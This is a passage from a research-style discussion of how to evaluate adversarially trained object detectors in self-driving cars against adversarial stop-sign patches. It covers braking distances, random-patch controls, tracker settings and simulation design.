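| 320 pixels, with selected parts at higher resolution | 0.28 | 3.07 | 0.4% |

Out of 465 drives, collision rates of 1.1% and 0.4% amount to only about five and two collisions. That difference was not statistically significant, but the difference in needless hard braking was. A comparison of ordinary and hardened detectors would probably also need far fewer drives to show a difference in braking errors than in collisions.

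The first two rows may also give a rough idea of how a loss of clean accuracy affects braking. A low-resolution image mostly hides small and distant objects, and robust detectors lost the largest share of their accuracy on these same kinds of objects. The 320-pixel version missed a third more braking episodes than the 960-pixel version. Adversarial training also changes the detector in other ways, so its effect could be smaller or larger.

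Distances give more information than a pass or fail result. Wu and colleagues recorded how far from the stop line the car stopped. Romano Martinez and colleagues recorded where the car began braking with both of their defences switched on. In one of the simulated towns they used, this was 36.0 metres from an unaltered sign and 25.6 metres from an altered one. The car stopped both times, so a count of violations would not have shown that it began braking about 10 metres closer to the altered sign.

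### What a sufficient test would include

The basic experiment would test a driving system with an ordinary detector and with an adversarially trained one, each with and without an attack. The two detectors should have the same architecture, training images and training time. A third detector trained on random patches would show how much of any benefit comes from optimizing the training attack, since random objects gave most of the protection in the lidar tests. Researchers should also train several copies of each detector so that the result doesn't depend on one unlucky training run. Lechner and colleagues apparently did not do this in their steering tests.

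The attacker needs a new patch for each detector, optimized with full knowledge of that detector and for its system-critical range. If adversarial training shortens the distance at which the detector first finds an unaltered sign, a patch designed for the ordinary detector's range would be optimized in large part for distances at which the hardened detector misses the sign even without a patch.

Tests should include a patch with a random pattern as a control. In one of the CARLA tests by Li and colleagues, a random patch on the car lowered YOLO v5's average precision from 99.8 to 24.3, and an adversarial patch lowered it only slightly more, to 16.5. Without the control, researchers might blame the adversarial pattern for damage that any large, unfamiliar patch would cause.

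Tests should also vary the rest of the car. A reasonable start would be to combine the three tracker settings in the 2023 study, from Apollo, Autoware and a research tracker, with gentle and firm braking and speeds from 25 to 35 mph. Each combination needs runs with unaltered signs, which the 2023 results lack for gentle braking. The tests also need objects other than stop signs, because the detector that Wu and colleagues trained on stop signs gave no protection against attacks on its detection of people.

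The runs without an attack need the most variety. They should include distant pedestrians, faded signs, and empty roads where any braking is a mistake. Because of the autumn crashes in the steering tests, they should also include seasons or lighting missing from the training data. Testers could use the imaginary objects of Pham and colleagues to find where a missed detection would change the planner's action, and put more test scenes there.

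Backup systems can hide a difference between detectors. The openpilot simulations include automatic emergency braking and a simulated driver who reacts 2.5 seconds after a warning. At 35 mph, the car travels 39 metres in that time, so the driver would usually react too late if the detector recognised a sign only 15 metres away. Emergency braking might still prevent a collision with a pedestrian. Running the simulations with and without these systems would show how the detector alone affects driving and how much of that effect remains when the backups are on.

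### A cheaper first step

Researchers could get a first estimate of both Δv and Δc for stop signs without building any of this. They could feed measured detection rates into a simulator, as Wang and colleagues did. They could test an adversarially trained detector on the same videos of unaltered signs, and would need to print and film only the new adaptive patches.

Even the tracker calculation alone is informative. At 35 mph, the car gets about 19 frames between 35 and 20 metres from the sign. The table shows the chance that a tracker which needs four detections in a row opens a record during that time, if misses are independent:

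| Share of frames in which the detector finds the sign | Chance that the tracker opens a record |
|---|---|
| 27% | 6% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 81% | 98% |

The top row corresponds to the success rate of SysAdv against the ordinary detector in the tests by Wu and colleagues, and the bottom row to its success rate against the detector trained on stop signs. If those rates held on the road, a car that would almost certainly run the stop sign with the ordinary detector would almost certainly stop with the adversarially trained one. But the rates come from a transfer attack on single photographs, many of which may show the sign from closer than 20 metres. If an adaptive patch reduced the detection rate to 50%, the car would still fail to register the sign in time in more than half of the approaches.

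This method would be less good at estimating small losses in performance when there is no attack. Each rate in the 2023 study came from at least 400 frames, and a detector that misses none of 400 could still have a true miss rate of about 0.75%. Neighbouring frames are also alike, so 400 of them carry less information than 400 independent frames. Replaying whole sequences of detections from many different roads, instead of drawing each frame separately, would preserve the long runs of misses that glare or a faded sign can cause.

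Replaying detection rates also treats the detector's performance as depending only on distance. Braking tilts the camera down, and swerving changes its angle to the patch. A closed-loop test that renders new images for the detector would include these effects, although rendered signs might not fool the detector in the same way as printed ones.
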